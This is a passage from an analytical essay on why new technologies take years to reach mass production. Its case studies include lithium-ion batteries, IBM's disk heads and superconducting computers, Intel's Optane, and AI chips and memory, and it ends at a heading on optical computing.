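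Sony also had suitable machines. To make magnetic tape, a factory spreads a slurry of particles on a long plastic film, dries it and cuts it into strips. Factories make battery electrodes in much the same way, using metal foil instead of plastic film. Workers then stack the electrode sheets with a separator in between and wind them into a roll. Compact discs were replacing cassettes, which left Sony with spare tape equipment, and its battery managers realized they could use it to make electrodes. This account comes from 1440, a digest of an IEEE Spectrum article.

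Sony still took about four years to get from Asahi Kasei's visit to the first sale. Yoshio Nishi, who led the work, described some of the problems to Flavell-While in *Yoshio Nishi*. The standard process for making the cobalt compound produced a very fine powder. Because of its large surface area, the powder could react all at once and start a fire if the cell was crushed, so the engineers developed a way to make coarser particles. They also added vents, a link that disconnects the cell if pressure builds up, and a separator whose pores close when it gets too hot. Meanwhile, Sony's sales staff opposed the project, and many battery companies thought nickel-metal hydride would be the next generation.

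A small change to a process can ruin a working design, as Nishi's team found with a later material, hard carbon. The team had always heated the carbon first and ground it afterward, but they reversed the order for the full-scale factory because heated carbon is very hard to grind. The resulting powder stored less lithium and barely stuck to the binder meant to hold it on the foil. The team discovered this on the day of the production line's opening ceremony, which Nishi skipped to look for a solution. A better binder eventually solved the problem.

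Asahi Kasei is a useful comparison with Sony because it started with almost the same cell. It entered the market in 1993, in partnership with Toshiba, seven years after the Boston batch. Sony's spare machinery probably explains some of the difference, but Sony also had eager product designers and an existing battery business. Comparing only two companies isn't enough to tell which of these mattered most.

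Accounts also differ on whether the first batteries powered camcorders or mobile phones. Most describe camcorders, and Nishi recalls approaching computer makers two or three years after the launch, with phone makers following soon after. Murata, which now owns the business, says mobile phones used Sony's cells in 1991. In both accounts, the first buyers were makers of expensive portable electronics.

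### From consumer products to cars and the grid

Gross and colleagues estimate that lithium-ion batteries took 27 years to go from the cobalt-oxide electrode in 1979 to wide use in 2006, with the first sale in 1991. The 2006 date covers only batteries in consumer products. It is the year the capacity in use passed 20% of its 2016 level. They estimated that capacity from annual sales, assuming that batteries last two or three years. This gave between 83 and 119 gigawatt-hours for 2016, and either assumption put the 20% mark in 2006. But lithium-ion made up half of all rechargeable battery sales by 1998, so it had displaced much of the competition long before it met their definition of wide use.

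Including cars would move the date of wide use well past 2006, since one electric car with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery holds as much energy as about 5,000 phones. It is more sensible to treat each market separately:

| Event | Year | Years since cobalt-oxide electrode (1979) | Years since Yoshino's cell (1985) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony sells its first cells | 1991 | 12 | 6 |
| Sony makes over a million cells in a year | 1992 | 13 | 7 |
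| Wide use in consumer products | 2006 | 27 | 21 |
| Tesla sells its first car, the Roadster | 2008 | 29 | 23 |
| Total sales of plug-in cars reach a million | 2015 | 36 | 30 |
| A 100-megawatt battery joins South Australia's grid | 2017 | 38 | 32 |

Physics Today's *Lithium-ion battery pioneers awarded Chemistry Nobel* (2019) includes hybrids in its figure for plug-in cars. Sales then accelerated, and the total reached 5 million by December 2018.

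As late as 2004, the all-electric car seemed to have no future. Eisler (2016), in *Cold War computers, California supercars, and the pursuit of lithium-ion power*, describes General Motors recalling and destroying its first electric model, and writes that most batteries seemed too expensive, heavy and weak to power a car on their own. Sony had by then been selling lithium-ion cells for 13 years. Viable electric cars came about two decades after Sony's success with the cells.

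### How falling prices opened new markets

According to Bored Reading's essay, the price of lithium-ion batteries per kilowatt-hour has fallen by more than 97% since the early 1990s. In 2018 dollars, cells cost roughly $7,500 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 and $180 in 2018. If the price fell at a steady rate, it dropped by about 13% a year:

price after t years = $7,500 × 0.871ᵗ

The table applies this formula to batteries of typical sizes. Actual prices fell less smoothly, and a car's battery pack costs more than its cells.

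| Year | Camcorder (10 watt-hours) | Laptop (50 watt-hours) | Electric car (60 kilowatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $75 | $375 | $450,000 |
| 1998 | $29 | $143 | $171,000 |
| 2004 | $12 | $62 | $75,000 |
| 2011 | $5 | $24 | $28,000 |
| 2018 | $2 | $9 | $11,000 |

A person buying an expensive camcorder in 1991 might well have paid $75 for a lighter battery. Laptops and phones came next, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Development of lithium-ion systems* lists them with camcorders as the main uses until about 2000. By this estimate, the Roadster's cells cost about $38,000, which was feasible in a car priced at around $100,000. Cells remained too expensive for an ordinary family car until the following decade.

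Grid storage has to be cheaper still, because its owner is paid for the electricity it delivers. Ignoring interest and losses,

storage cost per kilowatt-hour delivered = price per kilowatt-hour of capacity ÷ number of full charges in the battery's life

A battery that costs $7,500 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 500 charges adds $15 to the cost of each kilowatt-hour it delivers. At $180 and 4,000 charges, it adds 4.5 cents. These lifetimes are illustrative, but they show why a longer life helped the grid as much as a lower price.

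The batteries also got lighter. Sony's first generation of cells stored 80 watt-hours per kilogram, its second 120 and its third 155. First-generation cells for a 60-kilowatt-hour car would have weighed 750 kilograms, and third-generation cells 387. Progress was slow by the standards of electronics. *Start-ups as technology life cycle indicator for the early stage of application* reports that the capacity of a standard cylindrical cell rose from 900 to 3,500 milliampere-hours in 25 years, or less than 6% a year.

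Much of the fall in price came from manufacturing. The machines that coat electrodes became almost ten times as fast, which cut the capital needed for each unit of output by about 90%. Factories grew from a few tenths of a gigawatt-hour a year to tens of gigawatt-hours. In 1997 Goodenough's group found a cheaper positive electrode, iron phosphate, which contains no cobalt, lasts for many charges and is less likely to catch fire. It stores less energy, which is a drawback in a phone but acceptable in a grid battery.

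Lower battery prices attracted new customers, whose orders paid for bigger factories and further cost cuts. Government subsidies also helped sell electric cars, so battery prices alone don't explain when that market began to grow quickly. Still, the high prices that camcorder and laptop makers paid in the 1990s gave battery manufacturers years of production experience that car buyers could not have funded.

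### Sodium-ion and solid-state cells

Sodium-ion cells work like lithium-ion cells but use sodium, which is much more abundant. Researchers were moving sodium in and out of layered electrodes around 1980. In 2000, the former Moli researcher Jeff Dahn and a student showed that hard carbon could store sodium, which made it a practical negative electrode. The British start-up Faradion demonstrated an electric bicycle with sodium-ion cells in 2015.

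Small Chinese cars with sodium-ion batteries went on sale around the beginning of 2024, about nine years after the bicycle. That summer, a Chinese power company opened a 100-megawatt-hour storage station. Manufacturing was not the main obstacle, because sodium-ion cells can be made on much the same equipment as lithium-ion cells. Sodium-ion cells are heavier for the same energy. Their main attraction is lower cost, and much of that advantage disappeared when the price of lithium collapsed after 2022. The American sodium-ion company Natron closed in 2025.

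Solid-state cells replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid. Developers hope the solid will block dendrites and let them return to lithium metal, which stores far more energy than carbon. Michel Armand proposed polymer electrolytes in the late 1970s, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory made thin-film solid cells in the early 1990s. In 2011, Japanese researchers reported a solid that conducted lithium ions about as well as a liquid does. That year, a Paris car-sharing service began using cars with solid polymer batteries, which had to be kept hot to work.

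Developers of both types have missed dates:

| Company and technology | Original plan | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CATL, sodium-ion | Announced a cell in 2021 and planned a supply chain by 2023 | Launched a new range in April, with mass production planned for December |
| Toyota, solid-state | Said in 2017 that it would commercialize the cells in the early 2020s | Planned to launch cars with them in 2027 or 2028 |
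| QuantumScape, solid-state | Said in 2020 that production would begin in 2024 | Was making sample cells and showed a demonstration motorcycle |

Some Chinese cars on sale by 2025 had "semi-solid" batteries, which still contain some liquid electrolyte. These batteries are not evidence that anyone can mass-produce a cell without the liquid, so counting them as solid-state cells would understate the lag.

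Both newer technologies also have to compete with lithium-ion batteries that keep improving. In 2011 Nishi predicted that a credible alternative to lithium-ion would take at least another 20 years. Sodium-ion may become one sooner for small cars and grid storage, where weight matters less. For phones and long-range cars, Nishi's estimate still looked reasonable at the end of 2025.

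## What lengthens and shortens the lag

A new technology tends to reach mass production quickly if it replaces one part of a product that factories already make, and slowly if it depends on other parts that nobody can yet supply. It may never reach mass production if the established technology improves fast enough. The evidence for these three causes is better than that for early buyers, regulation or the cost of the first factory, but most of it comes from a few cases in which several causes acted at once.

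### Fit with existing factories

A manufacturer that can make a new device on its existing machines avoids most of the expense and much of the learning. Sony had this advantage in batteries because it had spare tape-coating equipment. A better-documented example is giant magnetoresistance, which went from a physics laboratory to disk drives in nine years.

A hard disk stores each bit as a tiny magnetized patch, and a head flying just above the surface reads it. From 1990, IBM's heads contained a metal strip whose electrical resistance changed slightly in a magnetic field. Smaller patches have weaker fields, so putting more data on a disk required a more sensitive strip. In 1988 Albert Fert in France and Peter Grünberg in Germany separately found a much larger change in resistance in stacks of very thin iron and chromium layers. Physics Today's *Discoverers of giant magnetoresistance win this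 year's physics Nobel* reports that resistance fell by 50% in Fert's stack at 4 degrees above absolute zero and by 1.5% in Grünberg's at room temperature.

Neither stack was any use in a disk drive. They needed strong magnetic fields, and the equipment that made them was unsuitable for a factory. Virgil Speriosu of IBM heard Fert present the result at a conference in Burgundy, and by 1990 Speriosu's group had built a more practical structure, the spin valve. It has two magnetic layers with copper between them. A neighboring material pins the magnetization of one layer in place, while the other layer turns with the field from the disk:

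resistance = lowest resistance + (largest change ÷ 2) × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two magnetizations. The designers set the resting angle at 90 degrees, where the cosine changes most evenly, so the signal was nearly proportional to the field.

The group made its layers by sputtering, in which fast particles knock atoms off a target and onto the wafer. IBM already made its old sensors in a similar way. Bruce Gurney, one of four researchers from the group interviewed in the Computer History Museum's *Invention, Development and Commercialization of GMR Heads* (2019), recalls that they wanted the new sensor to "drop in" for the old one and copied its materials and processing as far as they could.

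The spin valve still took seven years to reach mass production. IBM's recording-head engineers had plenty of work to do on the old sensor and saw no need for another. The first pinning material corroded, and it stopped pinning when it got warm. The solution included a layer of ruthenium 0.8 nanometers thick, which colleagues called unmanufacturable because the thinnest layer in production was 12 nanometers. In 1993 the researchers asked for a better sputtering machine, but they waited about two years for the money. The new machine then made worse sensors than the old one. Mustafa Pinarbasi worked out that stray oxygen in the old machine had been improving the surfaces next to the copper, so he added 30 seconds of oxygen before and after the copper layer.

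*IBM Deskstar 16GP (14GXP)* (Scranton, 2012) describes the last year of development from the point of view of the manager who led IBM's head team. In late 1996 IBM chose to put the sensor first in a large desktop drive that few people would buy, so that the factory could fill its orders even if yields were poor. The company announced the drive in November 1997. Almost immediately, accelerated aging tests suggested that the heads would lose sensitivity and fail. After two months of work the engineers found that the loss stopped at about 15%, and IBM approved the drive for shipment on 24 December. By 2000 every new hard disk had such a sensor.

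A good fit probably explains why IBM needed only a year once it had committed, but not when companies commit. Gate-all-around transistors go into existing fabs, yet they took 34 years to reach the market because chipmakers could do without them. Copper wiring took about five years, even though IBM had to replace the way it made wires on chips.

### Missing parts

A device usually has to work inside a larger system, and the rest of the system may not be ready. The Alto had to wait for cheap memory, and the liquid-crystal television had to wait for a transistor that worked on glass. The memory chip 3D XPoint, though, reached the market with this problem unsolved.

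Computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM, which is fast but loses everything when the power goes off, and store files in flash memory, which is cheaper and permanent but much slower. In July 2015 Intel and its partner Micron announced a memory that would fit between the two. They said it was permanent and up to 1,000 times as fast as flash, and that wafers were already going through their factory. The first products, which Intel sold as Optane, were storage drives that used the same connection as flash drives. Reviewers found them expensive and not very fast.

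The connection was to blame. In EEJournal's *Micron Bails, Intel Does Optane Alone*, the analyst Jim Handy estimates that even a memory with no delay at all would make such a drive only about 6 times as fast as a flash drive. The connection and other overheads must therefore take up about a sixth of a flash drive's time, and a faster memory can reduce only the other five-sixths:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1/6 + 5/6 ÷ speed-up of the memory)

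A memory 1,000 times as fast as flash gives a speed-up of 5.97, compared with 4 for one only 10 times as fast, so most of the laboratory advantage was of little use to a customer.

Intel planned to avoid the bottleneck by putting the chips in memory slots next to the processor. This required new processors, which came two generations late, and the memory modules did not go on sale until early 2019. Micron gave up in March 2021, citing "insufficient market validation" for the investment required (insideHPC, *Micron Updates Memory and Storage Strategy*, 2021). Intel followed in July 2022 and took a $559 million charge (Smith, *Intel To Wind Down Optane Memory Business*, 2022).

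However, customers still bought little Optane once the missing processors arrived. Gwennap argues in *Intel Finally Gives Up on Optane* that the product itself was to blame, because it was too expensive for most storage and too slow to replace DRAM. After a failure, it is easy to find a part that came late, but that part may not have been decisive. Engineers can also work around a missing part, as chipmakers did while they waited for EUV machines.

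### A buyer who will pay a high price early

The first units off a production line are the most expensive, and somebody has to buy them before the manufacturer can learn to make them cheaply. American missile and space programs bought early microchips. Handy (2017), in a talk to the memory industry, predicted that 3D XPoint would lose money for at least its first two years and that volume was perhaps the most important influence on its cost. In Handy's example, Intel could afford to lose $10 on the memory if it helped to sell a processor for $50 more, but Micron sold no processors and so had no such way to recover the $10.

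Intel was, in effect, its own early buyer, and by Gwennap's account it lost an estimated $7 billion before the final charge. The US National Security Agency (NSA) paid about a quarter of the cost of IBM's superconducting computer for a decade, but that project also failed. The NSA was paying for research, and a customer ordering finished machines might have pushed IBM harder. Even so, these cases suggest that early money gives a company time to reduce a product's cost and is wasted if the cost doesn't fall.

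### Regulation and standards

Rules can hold back a product that is ready to sell, as US spectrum policy held back cellular service for about five years. They can also create a market, as European and Japanese restrictions on lead did for tin-silver-copper solder.

Private standards have similar effects. Intel owned the interface that connected Optane modules to its processors. Computers with AMD processors could not use the modules, and even Micron, which made the chips, could not sell compatible ones. This reduced the number of possible customers for a product that needed high sales volume. But Optane was too expensive for most of the customers who could use it. A more open standard might therefore have changed little, or it might have raised volume enough to bring the price down, and there is no way to check which.

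### Yield and reliability

IBM's first attempt at a superconducting computer, which had about 100 staff by the end of 1956, is a good example of yield delaying a technology until it was too late. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when they are very cold. The project used the cryotron, a switch in which current in one superconducting wire creates a magnetic field that makes another wire resist. Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2012), in *Superconductivity at IBM*, report that in 1962 IBM was getting good yields on circuits of about 30 cryotrons, but that poor yields kept it from demonstrating a design with 2,300. If "good" means that half the small circuits worked, and failures are independent, the yield of the large one would have been

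0.5^(2,300 ÷ 30) = about 10⁻²³

or practically zero. IBM stopped in 1965. By then magnetic memories looked like a better investment, and silicon chips worked at room temperature.

IBM canceled its second superconducting computer for reasons other than yield. Critics had long maintained that nobody could control the computer's insulating films, which were only a few atoms thick, well enough for computer chips, but before the cancellation IBM built a production line in East Fishkill, New York, that did. Reliability testing may also add less to the lag than its length suggests, because engineers can do much of it alongside other work. Resolving the scare over IBM's disk heads took two months out of nine years.

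### The first full-scale plant, and new materials

Making a material in quantity is a different problem from discovering it. A laboratory may make less than a gram a day, while a factory may need to make more than a ton, according to Works in Progress' *Getting materials out of the lab* (2024), so output has to grow about a millionfold. Researchers can publish the properties of their best sample, but nearly everything a factory makes has to be good enough to sell. Repeating the laboratory process in a million test tubes would cost far too much in labor, so a company has to invent a different process, preferably a continuous one that runs on standard equipment.

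Larger equipment also changes the chemistry. A tank ten times as large in each dimension holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the surface through which heat can escape, so a reaction that stayed cool in a flask may overheat. Impurities also matter more, because a toxic by-product at one part per million amounts to only a microgram in a gram of material, which a chemist might never notice, but a gram in every ton.

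Laboratory tests can hide obstacles to production. Researchers often test a new battery electrode in a cell with practically unlimited lithium, but an electrode that does well there may ruin a real battery, where the lithium supply is fixed. Carbon nanotubes are extremely strong for their weight, but it is hard to make them longer than a few centimeters, which is too short for a cable.

After a company works out how to make a new material in a pilot plant, it has to pay for tests of how the material burns, bends and breaks, and then for a factory. Investors want to know who will buy the output, but customers can't experiment with a material that nobody makes cheaply. Carbon fiber spent decades in this position. Richard Millington patented a process for making it in 1960. Rolls-Royce tried it in aircraft engine blades in 1968, but impacts broke them, and the failure contributed to the company's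 collapse in 1971. Manufacturers sold carbon fiber as home insulation and then, more successfully, in golf clubs. The first airliner built mostly from it flew in 2009.

3D XPoint had a factory from the beginning, in a Utah plant that Intel and Micron had built for flash memory, so the price of a factory does not explain the delay. The plant stood partly idle for lack of orders, and Micron sold it to Texas Instruments, which put the price at $900 million, according to SemiAnalysis' *Micron Sells 3D X-Point Lehi, Utah Fab to Texas Instruments For $1.5B*. (Micron's figure of $1.5 billion includes equipment that it kept or planned to sell elsewhere.) A company confident of its customers can often raise the money for a plant, so the cost of the plant may matter mainly when demand is in doubt.

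### An incumbent that keeps improving

A new device has to beat the products on sale when it reaches the market, and these may be much better than the ones on sale when researchers demonstrated it. IBM's second superconducting computer is the classic example.

Its switch was the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by an insulator so thin that electrons can tunnel through it. Juri Matisoo of IBM showed in 1966 that a junction could switch in less than a billionth of a second. The junction also used very little power, so designers hoped to pack the circuits closely without overheating them. By the early 1980s, the project had grown to around 125 people and $20 million a year (Mody 2016, *Between research and development*).

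Physics Today reported in 1978 that Matisoo hoped for a computer 10 to 50 times as fast as IBM's best, which needed 58 nanoseconds for its simplest instruction. Wilhelm Anacker, who ran the project, expected heat to make semiconductors harder to improve. Two years later, IBM asked Emerson Pugh, a physicist and manager, to compare the Josephson junction with the silicon technology expected over the next 15 years. Pugh's committee estimated that a Josephson chip might be three to six times as fast as silicon for the same power. It also pointed out a fault called punch-through, in which a switch occasionally failed to reset before the next step of a calculation.

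Twelve of the 15 members of a task force then voted to cancel. One of the other three, the engineer Joseph Logue, argued that bad management had made it impossible to judge the technology, and got two years to prove it. An experimental set of circuits ran at 3.7 nanoseconds per cycle, about 16 times as fast as the computer of 1978, but a length of wire stood in for its fast memory, which nobody managed to design. By 1983 IBM expected the technology's lead over silicon to be only about threefold at launch and to shrink afterward, and it canceled the project on 23 September.

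According to Gallagher and colleagues, silicon's progress topped IBM's list of reasons for ending its superconducting computer program, but the veterans Mody interviewed disagree about which problem was decisive. Even if silicon had stopped improving in 1980, IBM's computer would still have lacked a suitable memory. A Japanese program partly settles the question, because it also ended, in 1989, without catching up with silicon. Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-kilobit superconducting memory in 1988, but by then IBM had a 5-kilobit silicon chip that responded in under a nanosecond at room temperature.

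The effect is easy to calculate. If the incumbent doubles in performance every T years and the new device stays as it is, then

lead after t years = initial lead ÷ 2^(t ÷ T)

and the lead is gone after T × log₂(initial lead) years. For a device ten times as good as an incumbent that doubles every two years, this is

2 × log₂(10) = 2 × 3.32 = 6.6 years

The integrated circuit took about eight years to go from demonstration to mass production. If a new device had ten times the incumbent's performance when demonstrated, and the incumbent improved 16-fold over the same lag, the new device would reach the market with about 63% of the incumbent's performance. Even a somewhat shorter lag would be a problem, since few customers will change suppliers, software and factories for a small improvement.

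Slower progress by the incumbent gives the newcomer longer:

| What the incumbent improves | Years to double | Years until a tenfold lead falls to twofold | Years until it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips since 2023 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| The example above | 2 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Energy efficiency of AI processors | 3 | 7.0 | 10 |
| Transistor density, at 15% every two years | 9.9 | 23 | 33 |

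The first row uses the growth rate in *Chip performance per dollar* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and the third row uses an earlier estimate by the same group. The last row is based on TSMC's 2-nanometer process, which fits about 15% more transistors into the same area than its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. In the industry's early decades, each process generation doubled transistor density, and the cost of a transistor fell by 20% to 30% a year, according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Hutcheson (2025) argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that the cost of a wafer is now rising faster than density.

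A replacement for the transistor may therefore have decades to catch up. A replacement for a whole AI chip has less than six years, because chip companies have kept improving the finished product even as transistors improved more slowly, presumably through better designs and packaging. Forecasters need to compare a new device with whatever it would replace.

Earlier warnings about silicon's limits were premature, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that it has run out of room now. Anacker expected trouble in 1978. The National Security Agency's *Superconducting Technology Assessment* (2005) judged that silicon had reached the limits of its scalability and looked at superconductors again, but silicon computers have improved enormously since. The current slowdown is better documented. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND,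 2D Materials*, write that improvements in chip density, power and cost have slowed to a crawl.

The formula understates how long a newcomer's lead lasts if the newcomer also improves. For example, if the newcomer becomes twice as good every four years and the incumbent does so every two, a tenfold lead lasts 13 years. But a laboratory device, unlike the incumbent, has no sales to pay for improvements.

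### How strong the evidence is

The ranking below reflects how convincing the evidence is that each cause changed the lag. A cause near the bottom may still be important.

| Rank | Cause | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing parts | Several independent cases, in some of which the device could not work at all without the part |
| 2 | Fit with existing factories and products | Detailed cases, plus Bento and Wilson's finding that ready substitutes had shorter formative phases |
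| 3 | Yield and reliability | Engineers measured the defects and recorded when they fixed them, as with sodium in transistors |
| 4 | Improving incumbent | IBM made formal comparisons at the time, but they explain a cancellation better than a delay |
| 5 | Regulation and standards | One well-dated delay, in American mobile phones |
| 6 | Early high-paying buyers | Good sales records, but no way to see what would have happened without the buyers |
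| 7 | Cost of the first plant | Hard to distinguish from doubtful demand |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Seven causes that are each present or absent can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways, but there are only a couple of dozen well-documented cases, which historians mostly chose because they were famous. The two main cases in this section differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. The disk sensor fitted IBM's factories, had a product and customers waiting for it, and replaced a part whose signal weakened as engineers made it thinner. The Josephson computer needed new factories, a refrigerator and a memory that nobody could design, and it competed with the fastest-improving technology in the world.

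Some causes of delay also reinforce one another. Few people bought 3D XPoint because it was expensive, and the low sales kept its price high. The effect of an improving incumbent is even harder to isolate, because a technology delayed for any other reason will face a better competitor when it arrives. Poor yields delayed the cryotron long enough for silicon to overtake it, so both contributed to its failure, but we can't tell from the records how much each contributed.

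## How long different kinds of AI hardware advance take

A new AI chip can go from the start of design to a data center in 15 to 20 months if an existing fab can make it with an existing manufacturing process. New kinds of memory and optical link have taken six to eight years from a first demonstration. The stacked-sheet transistor in the newest chips took eight years from IBM's demonstration to mass production at TSMC. No company has mass-produced a data-center chip that computes in a fundamentally new way, such as with light.

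These advances differ mainly in how much of the factory they change:

| Kind of advance | What changes in the factory | Example | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip design | The masks | Google's first TPU | Design begins | In data centers, 2015 | 15 months |
| New chip design | The masks | OpenAI's Jalapeño | Design begins, early 2025 | First deployment, late 2026 | About 20 months |
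| New memory, packaging or optical link | Some process steps and the packaging line | High-bandwidth memory | Samsung stacks memory chips, 2007 | First sale, 2015 | 8 years |
| New memory, packaging or optical link | Some process steps and the packaging line | Co-packaged optics | Intel demonstrates a switch, 2020 | Nvidia begins production, 2026 | 6 years |
| New process generation | Most of the recipe and many machines | Stacked-sheet transistor | IBM and partners, 2017 | TSMC mass production, 2025 | 8 years |
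| New computing principle | The device, its packaging and often the software | Lightmatter's photonic processor | Announced, 2020 | Not on sale | Over 6 years so far |

### New designs on an existing process

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google designed, verified, built and deployed its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months. The chip mainly multiplies and adds large grids of numbers, which is most of the work of running a neural network. Google had discussed special chips for its data centers as early as 2006, but the few programs that could use them ran on spare computers at almost no cost. The TPU project began after Google calculated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centers would need twice as much computing power.

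Google's engineers saved time by changing as little as possible around the chip. The TPU sat on a card that plugged into existing servers, and the server sent it instructions, which made the hardware simpler to design and debug. The engineers left out circuits for handling grids that are mostly zeros because these would have delayed deployment. They also used a 28-nanometer process, which was older than the 22-nanometer process used for the Intel processors in the same data centers. The TPU was still 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors it replaced. Slow memory held it back, and Jouppi and colleagues estimate that the memory from a graphics card of the time would have tripled its speed in practice.

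Even for a project as short as OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, the measured development time depends heavily on the chosen start event. OpenAI (2026) reports nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip made for one purpose. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the hiring of the team in mid-2024, which puts the tape-out in the autumn of 2025. Both times are shorter than the two to three years that HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives as usual from concept to tape-out.

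Tape-out came less than halfway through the process of getting the chip from initial design into a working data center. In June 2026, about eight months after tape-out, OpenAI had engineering samples running in a laboratory. In August it said to expect a limited number of systems that year and more in 2027, according to Axios's *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). By October it was installing the chips for its own use, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts*. The project therefore took about 20 months from initial design to installation, five months longer than the TPU, although Jalapeño is a far more complicated chip.

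OpenAI's engineers made the same kind of compromise as Google's. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, told Tom's Hardware that the team paired Jalapeño with an established AMD processor because Nvidia's new one was less mature and they wanted to avoid unnecessary risks.

Nvidia has shown how quickly an established supplier can increase production. Its Rubin platform combines a new graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, with five other new chips. The standard version has 72 of these GPUs in a rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator.

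| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Nvidia launches the Rubin platform |
| February | First samples go to customers |
| End of May | Nvidia announces that it is moving into full production |
| Quarter ending 25 October | Production shipments bring in nearly $20 billion |
| December | Nvidia is making more than 1,000 racks a month |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* dates the samples to February, and MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* gives a production figure of 72,000 GPUs a month for December. The gap of about nine months is close to the time a large fab takes to fill its production line. Nvidia calls this increase in production its fastest so far.

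Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026), but each one can take longer than that to develop. If each takes two or three years to reach tape-out, several teams must be working on different generations at once. OpenAI already overlaps its generations, and by August 2026 it was well into designing a second chip and had begun to plan a third.

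Other parts of the system can also hold up a finished chip. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reports rumors that a later Nvidia rack design has slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia's chief executive insisted that the company's plans were intact but did not address the rumored delay. Companies can also announce chips long before they introduce them. Amazon announced its fourth-generation Trainium chip in December 2025, and a year later it was still preparing to introduce the chip, according to Goldstuck in *AWS re:Invent*.

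These cases are a good basis for forecasting similar projects. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to design its own chips. OpenAI took a little over two years from hiring a team to installing its first systems. At a similar pace, Anthropic's first chips would be in data centers around the end of 2028. An experienced partner might shorten this, and a design error that requires new masks would add months.

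### Memory, packaging and optical links

A fast processor is wasted if it has to wait for data. Ordinary memory chips sit some distance away on the circuit board, with relatively few wires to carry the data. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips with thousands of tiny vertical wires running through them, and packaging puts the stack right next to the processor. The rate at which it can supply data is

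bytes per second = number of data wires × bits per second on each wire ÷ 8

The first generation of HBM had 1,024 data wires, each carrying 1 billion bits a second, for a total of 128 billion bytes a second. HBM4, the fourth major generation, has 2,048 wires, each carrying 8 billion bits a second at the standard speed. Each stack therefore supplies about 2 trillion bytes a second, 16 times as much as the first generation.

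Samsung announced a stack of memory chips with vertical wires in 2007, but the first graphics card with high-bandwidth memory went on sale only in 2015. The memory cells themselves were nothing new. Manufacturers had to learn to etch deep holes through the chips, fill them with metal, grind each chip thin and bond it to the next without breaking anything. One bad layer can spoil the stack, so the rule for early integrated circuits applies here as well. If each of 12 chips has a 95% chance of surviving, the yield is

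0.95¹² = 54%

and at 99% it is 89%. (The survival rates are invented, but 12 is a realistic number of layers.)

Once factories could make such stacks, a new generation took much less time. SK Hynix sent customers the first samples of HBM4 in March 2025. About a year later, Samsung reported that it had begun volume sales of HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin racks, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. Each GPU has eight stacks:

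8 × 72 × 1,000 = 576,000 stacks a month

for 1,000 racks. A forecaster who hears about "new memory" therefore needs to know whether it is another generation of something that factories already stack by the hundred thousand, or a new kind of memory cell like 3D XPoint.

Co-packaged optics is at an earlier stage. Data center switches normally convert electrical signals to light in modules that plug into the front of the box. The signals must first cross the circuit board, which takes more power as data rates rise. Co-packaged optics converts the signals in the same package as the switch chip, so they travel only a short distance in electrical form. Intel demonstrated such a switch in 2020. At the end of May 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that its first Ethernet switches with co-packaged optics were in production. It promised five times the power efficiency of networks with plug-in modules.

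Six years is a long time for a part that does the same job as existing parts. One reason for the delay is that optics inside a package are much harder to reach than a plug-in module, which a technician can replace in minutes, so buyers wanted evidence that the packaged optics would last. Plug-in modules also kept getting faster, which gave buyers less reason to switch. Nvidia named Oracle and two smaller cloud companies among the first adopters but gave no quantities, so 2026 can be treated as the start of production but not as confirmed mass production.

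The start-up Lightmatter is developing a similar idea for links between processors. According to its own timeline in *Building What Comes Next*, it presented its optical link, Passage, at a chip conference in 2022 and showed four racks of "production hardware" in 2025. Those three years do not include any sales in quantity.

### New process generations

AI chips often reach a new process generation late. TSMC began mass-producing 3-nanometer chips at the end of 2022. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which reached data centers almost four years later, uses this process. Defects are common in a fab's early output and affect large AI chips most, so phone makers, whose chips are smaller, can afford to buy wafers sooner.

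An AI company that follows this pattern with TSMC's 2-nanometer process would have its chips in data centers between about 2027 and 2029, 10 to 12 years after IBM demonstrated this type of transistor. Companies with enough money could move sooner and accept a poor yield, because a single AI processor sells for many times the price of a phone chip. But moving to a newer process brings less benefit than it used to, which may be why OpenAI accepted an older one in its first attempt.

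New process generations rarely surprise anyone, because fabs and toolmakers prepare for them years in advance. If a laboratory announces a new transistor that no fab has included in its plans, it is safe to assume the transistor won't affect data centers within five years.

### Computing with light

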